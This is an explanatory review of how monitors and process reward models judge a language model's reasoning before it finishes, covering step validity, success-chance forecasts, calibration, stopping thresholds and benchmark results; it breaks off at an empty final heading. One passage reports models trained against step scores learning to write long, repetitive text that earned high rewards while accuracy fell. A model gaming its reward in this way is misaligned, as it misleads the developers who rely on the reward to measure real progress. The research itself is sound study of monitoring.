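# Judging an AI's chain of reasoning before it reaches an answer

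## Three questions about an unfinished chain of reasoning

A reasoning trace is the text that a large language model writes while it works on a question, up to and including the final answer. Current models write long traces in which they derive intermediate results, check them, abandon an approach and try another. Developers encourage this mainly because models answer better when they write out their reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that the text is also useful because another model can read it. A monitor is a program or model that reads a trace and may flag it as going wrong. It judges the written argument, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

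Researchers divide a trace into steps. Sometimes they prompt the model to write numbered lines, but more often they cut the text at blank lines. This is crude, because some models put blank lines in the middle of a thought and others pack several inferences into one paragraph. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 maths solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model redraw the step boundaries before experts marked the errors. A prefix is the question plus the trace up to some step, with everything later hidden or not yet written.

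Judging is easier with the whole trace, but waiting for it can waste computation. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on competition maths and found that over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. The failing traces were also much longer than the successful ones, and most of the extra length was reasoning that followed sensibly from the early mistake. Agents, the models that edit files or operate other software, may also take an action that nobody can undo before the trace is complete. *StepSafe* (2026) therefore labels an agent's proposed next action from the visible history alone, and an automatic check rejects any label that refers to a later event. Developers also want step-by-step judgements for training, because a single mark for the final answer gives little information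 about which steps earned it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using step scores as rewards in training and to prune weak branches when a model searches among partial solutions.

### One problem, two traces

In a school problem, a teacher has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 20 pencils. How many are left? The answer is 76.

Trace A starts with "12 × 8 = 86", then rechecks the product and gets 96, and finally subtracts 20 and answers 76. Trace B starts with "12 + 8 = 20", continues with "20 − 20 = 0" and answers 0. Every equation in Trace B is true, but its plan is wrong.

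After reading the first line of either trace, someone could ask whether every step so far is valid, whether the trace will end in a correct answer, or whether it could still be corrected. People often treat these as a single question, such as "is it going wrong?", and the two traces show why that causes confusion.

Validity concerns only what the model has already written. The first error is the earliest step that states something false or does not follow from the steps before it. In Trace A, that is the opening line. Trace B is harder to judge, because a checker that looks only at the equations would pass all of it. But the opening line adds boxes to pencils, which does not count pencils, so a checker that compares each step with the question would stop there. The ProcessBench annotators would also reject that line, since their instructions count misunderstanding the problem as an error,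 as well as miscalculating.

Definitions of the first error also differ in borderline cases. Yeadon and colleagues do not count it as an error when a model tries an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it. They do count a false claim made along the way, so Trace A's 86 is an error even though the model fixes it one line later. They also accept a plausible but unproved claim, whereas *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, which can come earlier. Even under a shared definition, labelers often disagree. When Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two models, the two agreed on 95.6% of final answers. Where both named a first error, they picked the same step only 51.4% of the time.

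The second question is how likely a given model, continuing from a prefix, is to end with a correct final answer. This probability is the prefix's success chance. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes it as qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s≤ₜ), where x is the question and s≤ₜ the steps up to step t. Nobody can observe qₜ directly, so it is usually estimated from rollouts, which are fresh continuations sampled from the prefix. Suppose a model continues ten times from "12 × 8 = 86" and reaches the correct answer, 76, in seven of them, then continues ten times from "12 + 8 = 20" and reaches 76 once. The estimates are 0.7 and 0.1.

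The words "a given model" matter in that definition because a stronger model might notice the slip every time. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had two models continue from the same steps and labelled a step correct if any continuation succeeded. The two models' labels matched for only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

Rescue is the most permissive question. Its simplest version is whether at least one rollout succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares the share of K continuations that reach the right answer with a yes-or-no value that is "yes" if any of them does. The two estimates can differ widely. If each rollout has a 0.1 chance of success, at least one of eight independent rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The opening line of Trace B, which leads to a wrong answer nine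 times in ten, would therefore pass this test more often than not.

| Prefix | Every step valid? | Success chance (illustrative) | Can it still be rescued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A after "12 × 8 = 86" | No | 0.7 | Yes |
| Trace A after the recheck | No, 86 is still in the text | 1.0 | Yes, the repair is already there |
| Trace A, complete | No | 1 | It has recovered |
| Trace B after "12 + 8 = 20" | Equation yes, plan no | 0.1 | Yes |
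| Trace B, complete | Equations yes, plan no | 0 | Only if someone reopens it |

Recovery, in the table's third row, means reaching a correct final answer after an error has appeared in the trace. Zhu and colleagues use a looser measure. They restart from the last valid step before the error and call the failure "locally recoverable" if at least one new continuation succeeds. More than 20% of failed traces qualified. For Trace B, this would mean restarting from the question alone.

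A prefix's chance of success can also depend on outside help. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed traces at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each to estimate the chance of success without help. They then repeated the exercise with a short instruction added. Inserting the instruction into the model's own reasoning barely changed the result, but sending the same text as a new user message raised success substantially. A low chance of success therefore does not show that a prefix is beyond help. It may partly reflect the token limit, because the cut traces kept their original length budget and late prefixes had little room left to finish.

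In some puzzles a program can settle the matter exactly. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts a trace into a tree of intermediate results and separately tests whether a result follows, whether a correct solution is still reachable from that point, and whether the committed answer is correct. One of its puzzles is the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. A model that starts with 1 + 1 = 2 has taken a valid step, but the branch is dead because the remaining numbers, 2, 4 and 6, cannot make 24. The model can still go back to the original four numbers, so a dead branch does not mean the whole trace will fail.

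### How often the answers disagree

The distinction between valid reasoning and a correct answer matters in practice because, on hard problems, models often reach the right answer with an error in their reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 traces from three leading models on difficult physics questions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no errors in the reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning, which is about one in six of the right answers. In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions that contain an error rises with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set.

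However, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, on the grounds that a wrong argument seldom produces the right number. ProcessBench found a rate of 18.8% on problems from the same source. The gap may come from the solutions, since ProcessBench used 2024-era open models, or from the judging, since ProcessBench relied on human experts and the newer paper on a language model. Right answers with flawed reasoning do appear in the newer paper where guessing is easy. When asked which of two responses was better, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly but gave a flawed critique 26% of the time.

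Much of the literature nonetheless merges the questions. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses an older definition that counts a step as a significant error if it is incorrect or if it makes the correct solution unreachable unless the model revises it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) defines a wrong state as one from which the trace can no longer yield the correct answer, and by that definition Trace A was never in a wrong state. Zhu and colleagues count a step as invalid only if its error prevents a correct answer, so their finding about early failures excludes mistakes the model later fixed.

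The term "process reward model" has the same ambiguity. It refers to a model that scores steps for use in training or search. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers mean a score for step correctness and others a forecast of eventual success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that confusing the two hurts error detection. A model they trained on labels from rollouts was clearly worse at locating first errors than one trained on human step labels, even though the rollout-trained model had more than three times as much data.

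### Why errors carry forward in the labels

Most benchmarks for step checking count a prefix as wrong from its first error onward. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each prefix a label y, which is 0 if the prefix is clean and 1 if it contains an error, and notes that yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ. The label can change from 0 to 1 but never back, because a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one. Trace A is therefore labeled 1, 1, 1, and Trace B is labeled 1, 1 if the checker flags the plan.

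The convention exists because steps after an error have no clear label. In Trace B, "20 − 20 = 0" is correct arithmetic but gives the wrong number of pencils, because the first 20 should have been 96. Zheng and colleagues describe a solution that miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, then does correct algebra with the 2. The task in their benchmark is to find only the earliest error, which avoids the problem.

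Researchers who label the later steps anyway disagree on how to judge them. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, does not mark an unchanged later step wrong just because an earlier step was wrong. By analogy, "20 − 20 = 0" could pass. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) passes a step that only restates an earlier mistake but fails one that uses the mistake to advance the argument, as Trace B's second step does. Yang and colleagues also fail steps that build on an error, but they count a step as correct if it repairs the error or makes a sound fresh start. Under their rule, Trace A has one wrong step followed by two correct ones.

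Carrying errors forward is least suitable when a model corrects itself. Yang and colleagues gave three open process reward models two sets of solutions that all ended correctly, one without errors and one with errors that the model solving the problem had later fixed. The best of the three accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones, while the weakest accepted 79% and 27%. Rejecting a corrected solution is right if errors carry forward, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to forecast the answer. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting whatever the model has retracted and judging only the reasoning that remains. Trace A would then become error-free at its second step. They present this as a conceptual extension and report no test of it.

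### What each method needs to see

Step checking checks each step against the question and the steps before it, usually with a step-level verifier, a model trained on labelled steps. Outcome prediction estimates how likely the chain so far is to lead to a correct answer. Formal checking passes steps to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language.

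These approaches need different kinds of access. A step-level verifier needs only the text. Outcome prediction can also work from text, but many versions use the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), or its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. Estimates from rollouts require running the model and having a known answer to grade the results against. Formal checking requires every claim to be in a formal language, so a machine must first translate ordinary prose into that language, a process called autoformalization. The translation has to capture what a step means as well as what it literally states, because Lean would accept "12 + 8 = 20" regardless of what the numbers stand for.

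Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, call a method black-box if it uses text or output probabilities and gray-box if it uses activations. Their own white-box method replaces parts of an 8-billion-parameter model with more interpretable substitutes, traces how these influence one another during a reasoning step, and trains a classifier on the resulting graph. A customer who sees only a model's text could not do this, and the researchers consider that it requires too much computation for routine use.

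### Scoring a monitor

Before anyone can score a monitor, they have to decide whether it should catch errors in the reasoning or traces that would end in a wrong answer. Trace A contains an error but would have ended correctly, so a flag on its opening line is a hit by the first standard and a false alarm by the second.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad traces flagged and the share of good traces left alone. Suppose 10 traces in 100 are bad. A monitor that never flags anything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, no better than chance. A monitor that flags 8 of the 10 bad traces and leaves 72 of the 90 good ones alone scores (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8, but 18 of its 26 flags are false alarms. When failures are rare, a monitor can score well even if most of its flags are wrong.

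Many monitors output a risk score and leave the threshold to the user. AUROC measures how well such a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a random failing trace gets a higher risk score than a random succeeding one, with ties counting half. If two failing traces score 0.9 and 0.4 and three succeeding ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The failing trace scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring again gives 0.5 on average.

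The same calculation works for single steps, where Zhao and colleagues' method scored 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic and 0.70 on grade-school word problems. The best rival method scored 0.76 and 0.63. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of incorrect steps, Zhao and colleagues' method also wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps in the arithmetic and 80% in the word problems, which would make it hard to use as an alarm on the word problems.

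Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor gives 100 prefixes a success chance of 0.7, about 70 of them should end correctly; if only 50 do, it is overconfident. A monitor can rank prefixes well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A calibrated monitor may also rank no better than chance. The models in Yeadon and colleagues' study answered correctly on 65% of traces, so a monitor that gave every trace a success chance of 0.65 would be calibrated on that set, with an AUROC of 0.5.

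## What probability theory says about the best possible early warning

An ideal monitor would give, at every prefix, the exact probability that the model will finish with a correct answer. It would still miss some failures until late, because the model would not yet have generated the steps that cause them. Probability theory describes how well this ideal monitor could do, and a real monitor given the same prefixes cannot do better.

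Vₜ is the success chance after step t, written earlier as qₜ. The V stands for "value function", the reinforcement learning term for the reward an agent can expect from its current position. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the value of a prefix equals its success chance.

The definition applies only if someone can check the answer, because otherwise there is no event to assign a probability to. The model, sampling settings and token limit must also be fixed.

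If a developer turns sampling off, the model always writes its most probable next token, so the prefix determines the rest of the trace and Vₜ is 0 or 1 from the start. Finding out which may still require running the model to the end. In that case, the results below apply to the best estimate a monitor could form from what it has seen so far, averaged over many questions.

### Why the success chance does not drift

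Suppose Vₜ is 0.6 and the model is about to write one of two steps, each with probability one half. One would raise the success chance to 0.9 and the other would lower it to 0.3. The average of the two is 0.6, the same as the present value. It has to be, because the present value already averages over everything the model might write next:

E[Vₜ₊₁ | prefix t] = Σₛ Pr(next step is s | prefix t) × Pr(correct | prefix t, then s) = Vₜ

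A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. *Just on Time* (2026), which is about a different type of language model, also relies on the fact that the probability of a fixed event is a martingale as the context grows.

One consequence is that the current value of Vₜ alone doesn't predict whether it will rise or fall on average. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test the beliefs that models express. On forecasting questions, contested value questions and paper reviews, a second model rated how strongly the reasoning supported a given conclusion. The updates were widely predictable, with models tending to move further in the direction they already leaned. A model's stated confidence is therefore a doubtful substitute for Vₜ, at least on open-ended questions.

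Vₜ tends to rise among traces that succeed, so plots of those traces alone can give the impression that it drifts upward in general. In the example above, the average next value is 0.75 among traces that go on to succeed and 0.375 among those that fail. Weighting these by the chances of success and failure, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.6 again. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average never falls among traces that end correctly, although the individual curves measured in the paper often dropped and sometimes jumped only near the end. A monitor can't use this upward trend because it applies only to traces that succeed, and the outcome isn't known while the trace is still running.

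Vₜ is the probability, given the trace up to step t, that the model's final answer will be correct. It reaches 1 only when every continuation the model could sample ends correctly, and 0 only when none does. The expected squared changes in Vₜ, added up over the whole trace, equal V₀(1 − V₀), which is 0.24 for a question the model gets right 60% of the time. Early warning depends on how much of this total comes from changes early in the trace.

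The uncertainty left at a prefix is Vₜ(1 − Vₜ). In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) found that measured success rates on maths problems often level off well before the end of a trace. They therefore estimate a bound on this uncertainty to decide how much of each trace to use in training.

But suppose Vₜ stays near 0.6 for some question until the last few steps. Until then, the best prediction is that the trace will succeed, which is right about 60% of the time. No monitor can do better, even one that reads the model's activations, because the model computes them from the prefix and they contain no information about random choices it has yet to make.

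A monitor could still rank traces from different questions, since V₀ is higher for easy questions than for hard ones. In one of Davidov and colleagues' experiments on olympiad problems, a model answered 43% correctly. The best filter based only on the question raised accuracy to 69% by keeping the 10% of cases it rated most promising. A good AUROC at an early prefix may therefore show only that the monitor can tell hard questions from easy ones.

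### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose the ideal monitor halts a trace the first time Vₜ, the chance of success at step t, falls to c or below. On average, at most a fraction c of the halted traces would have succeeded, because each had at most that chance when it was stopped. This holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, provided the halting rule uses only what is visible at the time.

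The same monitor eventually flags every failure, because Vₜ is 0 once the model has committed to a wrong answer. This is a weak guarantee, since the flag may arrive only with the final token. The theory does not determine how early the flags come.

The bound limits the share of halted traces that were good, but people often want to limit the share of good traces that the monitor halts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces would succeed, c is 0.1, and the monitor halts all 400 failures. It can then halt at most 44 good traces, about 7% of them, because 44/444 is just under 0.1. If only 100 of the 1,000 would succeed and the monitor halts all 900 failures, it can also halt every good trace and still satisfy the bound, because 100/1,000 is exactly 0.1.

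*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a perfectly calibrated score with this problem. The score is 0.005 for 99% of cases and 0.5 for the rest. Someone who wants at most 1% false alarms might reject everything scoring below 0.01. Only 0.5% of the rejected cases would have succeeded, but those few make up about half of all successes.

To control false alarms among good traces directly, Sadhuka and colleagues use a ratio that takes the overall success rate π into account:

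Mₜ = [(1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ] × [π/(1 − π)]

Here Vₜ is the success chance given the verifier scores so far, and the ratio Mₜ measures how much more likely those scores are in a failing trace than in a succeeding one. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α in a succeeding trace is at most α, so the monitor can check after every step without weakening the guarantee. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it should halt when the success chance falls to about 0.07 if 60% of traces succeed, but only at about 0.006 if 10% do.

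Real monitors have to estimate the ratio, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Sadhuka and colleagues capped the false-alarm rate at 40%. A threshold on the raw verifier score produced a rate of 60%, and a version of Ville's rule with an estimated ratio produced 41%. Their method records the highest ratio reached by each labelled trace that succeeded and sets the threshold from those peaks. It produced 31% false alarms and caught 78% of failures. To hold false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful traces.

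Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use no labelled examples. They track a signal, such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at each step that the signal will fall. If the signal has no tendency to fall, the gambler can't expect to profit, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%. If the gambler gets there, the monitor abandons the trace. A second gambler bets on a high signal and triggers an early answer. The 5% limit covers only false alarms about the signal. A trace with a falling signal can still be on its way to a correct answer, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens.

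### When each step gets its own verdict

Many step checkers do not estimate Vₜ at all. They pass or fail each step, and a single failed step flags the trace. Suppose a checker wrongly fails a sound step with probability a, independently each time. The probability that it flags a clean trace of n steps at least once is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a checker's mistakes are independent and it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it will flag about 55% of flawless 40-step traces (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Keeping that figure to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per step. Zhao and colleagues' method has a false-alarm rate of 37% on arithmetic steps, so under the same assumption only about 1% of flawless ten-step traces would pass without a flag.

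*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) derives the same build-up of false alarms for a program that searches for a solution and uses a verifier to decide whether to abandon each branch. With m checks, the tolerable false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as 1/m. Misses do less damage because exploring a dead branch only wastes time, while abandoning a good one can lose the solution permanently. Having several routes to a solution also helps, so the formula for one route gives a lower bound on how often the search succeeds.

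A checker's mistakes on neighbouring steps are rarely independent. If it wrongly rejects some notation, it will reject it every time it appears. For traces of 40 steps, a false-alarm rate of 2% per step could mean that only 2% of clean traces get flagged, if all the false alarms fall on the same few traces, or that 80% do, if no clean trace receives more than one. If the checker wrongly fails 20% of steps in one clean trace out of ten and none in the others, the average is still 2% per step, but it flags almost exactly 10% of clean traces. The false-alarm rate per step is therefore a poor guide to the rate per trace, which has to be measured on whole traces.

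The multiplication can be made exact even when the steps aren't independent. *Linking Process to Outcome* does this for errors, using the chance h(k) that step k goes wrong given that no earlier step did. The chance of getting through t steps without an error is then the product of the terms 1 − h(k). The same algebra works for false alarms. Such a product can never rise, which fits the paper's assumption that a wrong state is permanent, but Vₜ can rise, as it does in Trace A when the model rechecks 12 × 8.

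### How rare failures make flags less reliable

The share of a monitor's flags that are right depends heavily on how often the model fails. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of failures (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of successes (its specificity). If 10% of traces fail, it flags 70 failures and 90 successes in every 1,000 traces, so only about 44% of its flags are right. On the difficult physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, about 35% of traces had a wrong answer, and at that rate 79% of the same monitor's flags would be right. At a failure rate of 1%, fewer than 7% of its flags would be right. Switching to a better model can therefore make each flag less likely to be right, even if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

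### Ranking, calibration and the cost of acting

Whether a monitor needs accurate probabilities depends on how people use its scores. If a team halts a fixed share of traces, such as the worst-scoring 10%, only the ranking matters, as Davidov and colleagues note. If the team halts every trace whose probability of success is below a set threshold, the probabilities must be accurate.

Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found that good probability estimates don't guarantee good ranking. They measured the quality of probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, their simplest tracker had a Brier score 0.182 lower than a moving average, but its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.107 below that of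 the best standard baseline.

Training labels also affect what a score means. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) shows that if every prefix is given the final answer's label, the best possible predictor is Vₜ. If the label instead starts near 0.5 and moves gradually towards that label, the best predictor also depends on how long the remaining trace is likely to be, so two prefixes with the same chance of success can get different scores.

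Given an accurate Vₜ, the threshold follows from the costs. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning a failing trace that runs to the end. Let F be the cost of throwing away a trace that would have succeeded, and R the cost of a restart, which the team pays every time it halts. Halting is cheaper on average when

R + Vₜ × F < (1 − Vₜ) × M, that is, when Vₜ < (M − R)/(M + F)

Suppose the loss is M = 10 for a miss, F = 10 for a false alarm and R = 2 for a restart. The monitor should then halt when the probability of success is below 0.4. If the loss from a miss is 100, perhaps because an agent is about to delete someone's files, the threshold rises to 0.89. If the loss from a restart is greater than the loss from a miss, the monitor should never halt.

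This assumes that restarting reliably fixes the problem, but it often doesn't. A new attempt at the same question succeeds with probability V₀, so restarting makes sense only when Vₜ has fallen far enough below V₀ to justify the extra computation. If the model solves a question one time in ten, a Vₜ of 0.1 is normal, and restarting wouldn't improve the chance of success.

Davidov and colleagues combine these considerations into a single number, the value of the fallback, and halt when Vₜ drops below it. They prove that with exact knowledge of Vₜ, this is never worse than letting every trace finish. It can be worse than waiting another step, though, depending on how often traces recover. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.4 and Vₜ is 0.3, but the next step will raise Vₜ to 0.9 with probability one third and otherwise lower it to 0. Halting now is worth 0.4. Waiting one step and then deciding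 is worth (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.57, minus the value of the compute the extra step uses.

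## Step-level verifiers tested on solutions with a known first error

Researchers usually test a step-level verifier on finished solutions in which an expert has marked the first error, if there is one. The verifier has to identify the same step or report that the solution has no error. The test takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model that wrote the solution. How well the results apply to reasoning still in progress depends on how the verifier reads the text and what its training labels meant.

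ProcessBench set the pattern. It takes a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions, where only the exact first wrong step counts as a hit, and its accuracy on clean solutions, where the verifier must flag nothing. The harmonic mean of the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it is low if either rate is low, and a verifier that accepts every solution scores 0. Math-Shepherd, an early 7-billion-parameter verifier, located 32.4% of the errors in the grade-school part of the benchmark and accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions. Its F1 is 47.9, while the ordinary average of the two rates would be 62.

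### How a verifier scores each step

Most step-level verifiers are ordinary language models with a small addition. The developer feeds in the question and then the steps, with a marker token after each step, and reads a score at each marker. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* the score comes from the raw values, or logits, that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

r = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

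With logits of 2 and 0, the step scores 0.88. Other verifiers apply a small classifier to the model's activations at the marker, and this classifier also outputs a number between 0 and 1.

Training then pushes each score rₜ towards a label yₜ, usually by minimising the cross-entropy:

Loss = −Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive.

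*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a variant for data that give only the position of the first error. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. It is 0.10 for step 1 and 0.18 for step 2, and the remaining 0.22 is the probability of no error. Training raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled position. Steps after the first error don't affect the loss.

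These models read from left to right and use only the tokens so far, so the score at the third marker is the same whether or not a fourth step exists. A developer can therefore score every prefix of a finished solution in one pass and get the same scores the verifier would have given while the solution was being written. The usual rule for identifying the first error, taking the first step whose score falls below a threshold, also works on an unfinished solution.

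Some verifiers use later steps to judge earlier ones. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes BiPRM, which does this by adding a second pass from the end of the solution to the beginning. More commonly, researchers give a general-purpose model the whole solution and ask for the first wrong step. The model then has the final answer in its prompt when it judges step 1, so its benchmark score measures how well it judges complete solutions. It might do worse on partial ones.

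### Combining step scores

Verifiers also help choose among complete answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks one, so each solution needs a single score. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, that single score could be the minimum (0.4), the product (0.29), the mean (0.78) or the last step's score (0.9).

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, the minimum makes sense, because one invalid step makes the argument invalid. The product makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is sound given that the earlier ones were, but it falls as the solution gets longer, even when every step scores well. If each score is the chance that the solution will succeed, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying would count the same doubts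 repeatedly. In a live trace, the running minimum can't rise after a low score, but the latest score can.

The choice between the last score and the product of the scores may matter less in practice than this suggests. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that the last score is only marginally better for picking answers, even though its verifier is meant to judge whether steps are correct.

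### Human labels and rollout labels

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, in which human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to 12,000 problems. It is still the standard human-labelled training set. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) say in *ScalePRM* that the main obstacles to producing more training data are that human annotation is expensive and that the cheaper alternatives require known answers.

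The best-known cheap alternative is Math-Shepherd, also from 2023. Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled each step by sampling rollouts from it and checking their final answers. In the yes-or-no version, a step counts as correct if at least one rollout reaches the known answer.

Such a label measures whether the model can still succeed, which is different from whether the step is valid. In Trace A, the false opening line, "12 × 8 = 86", had an illustrative success chance of 0.7. With eight independent rollouts, the probability that at least one recovers from the error and succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁸, or more than 99.99%, so the line would almost certainly be labeled "correct". The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a sound first step is labeled "wrong" with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. More rollouts make this second mistake less likely but the first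 more likely.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared yes-or-no rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Across rollouts from seven models, agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, so using a stronger model didn't remove the disagreement.

The paper's first remedy is to have another model read each successful rollout. If the rollout succeeded by revising the step being examined, it counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement to only 67% to 71%. The second remedy addresses sound steps that were labeled as bad. The verifier repeatedly replaces training labels that differ sharply from its own scores, then retrains. Starting from the same traces, a 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 30.4 on ProcessBench with the raw labels, 44.3 with the first remedy and 57.4 with both.

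In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The verifier trained on raw rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the fully corrected one gave it 35.8. In another problem, a correct conversion from base 3 got only 40.3 from the raw version and 89.1 from the corrected one.

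All of this is noise only if the label is supposed to measure validity. For forecasting the final answer, 0.7 is the right value for the slip in Trace A.

Jia and colleagues went further and discarded the rollout labels, keeping only the Math-Shepherd solutions and whether each final answer was correct. Their verifier gives every prefix a probability of containing an error, and training combines these into one prediction for the whole trace, with more weight on the higher probabilities. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for the same base model trained on the rollout labels. Human labels still do better. Rahman and colleagues list a score of 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

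In a failed version of Jia and colleagues' method, training used only the highest probability in each trace. The verifier learned to judge the last prefix and gave an uninformative value at all the earlier ones, so it could tell good solutions from bad ones at the end but would have been useless as a live monitor. Their actual method uses a weighting that guarantees every prefix some influence on the loss. But it assumes that a right answer means clean reasoning, which is often false on hard problems, as the physics traces showed.

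### Conditional reward modelling

One model can also produce both validity scores and outcome forecasts. *Linking Process to Outcome* uses conditional reward modelling to train a verifier that outputs the error chance h described earlier for each step. It then multiplies the values of 1 − h to forecast the chance that the final answer will be correct. If three steps have h = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The reward for each step is log(1 − h), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the forecast.

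Training raises the forecast for solutions that succeed and lowers it for solutions that fail. For failed solutions, it also raises the estimated probability that the trace went wrong at the labelled step. These location labels are essential to the verifier's accuracy. In a test on MATH-500, a small model wrote 128 answers to each problem, and the verifier picked one. Without location labels, its picks were right 38.2% of the time, which is worse than taking the most common answer (44.8%). Its accuracy rose to 47.6% with a tenth of the labels and 56.6% with all of them.

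An ordinary step classifier trained on the same data reached 54.6%, so the conditional structure added only about 2 points in this test. It helped more in reinforcement learning, where models trained against ordinary step scores learned to write long, repetitive text that earned high rewards while their accuracy fell. Models trained against the conditional scores did not develop this problem.

The researchers also pooled answers to different questions and ranked them by score. The conditional verifier ranked correct answers higher than the other methods did, which matters for a monitor that applies one threshold to every question. But the location labels come from Math-Shepherd's rollouts, so a false step can still pass if later steps can repair it.

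### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers described so far produce only numbers. Others, which Zheng and colleagues call generative in their survey, write a critique of each step before giving a verdict. The hope is that a model that redoes a calculation will catch more mistakes than one that only reads it.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether written reasoning improves a verifier. They fine-tuned one version of a 14-billion-parameter model to give only verdicts and another to explain each verdict first. The verdict-only version did slightly better on ProcessBench, scoring 67.5 against 65.7. The comparison covers only one training recipe, but it shows that written reasoning doesn't automatically make a verifier better.

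Better labels made more difference. To label the training data, a 32-billion-parameter model judged every solution 16 times, and each step got the majority verdict. The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels matched the majority verdict on 89% of steps and a single judgement on 76%. Training on single judgements gave ProcessBench scores of 63.9 without explanations and 59.8 with them.

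Showing the labelling model the correct final answer also helped, but less than voting did (66.4 and 63.2). Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the answer distracting the model from the steps. The model tends to pass flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer and to fail sound steps in solutions that reach a wrong one.

Training a model to solve problems does not necessarily make it a better verifier. *LeanPRM* used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3 to 71.2. The same model improved as a verifier when it was rewarded for labelling steps correctly.

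### What the benchmarks measure

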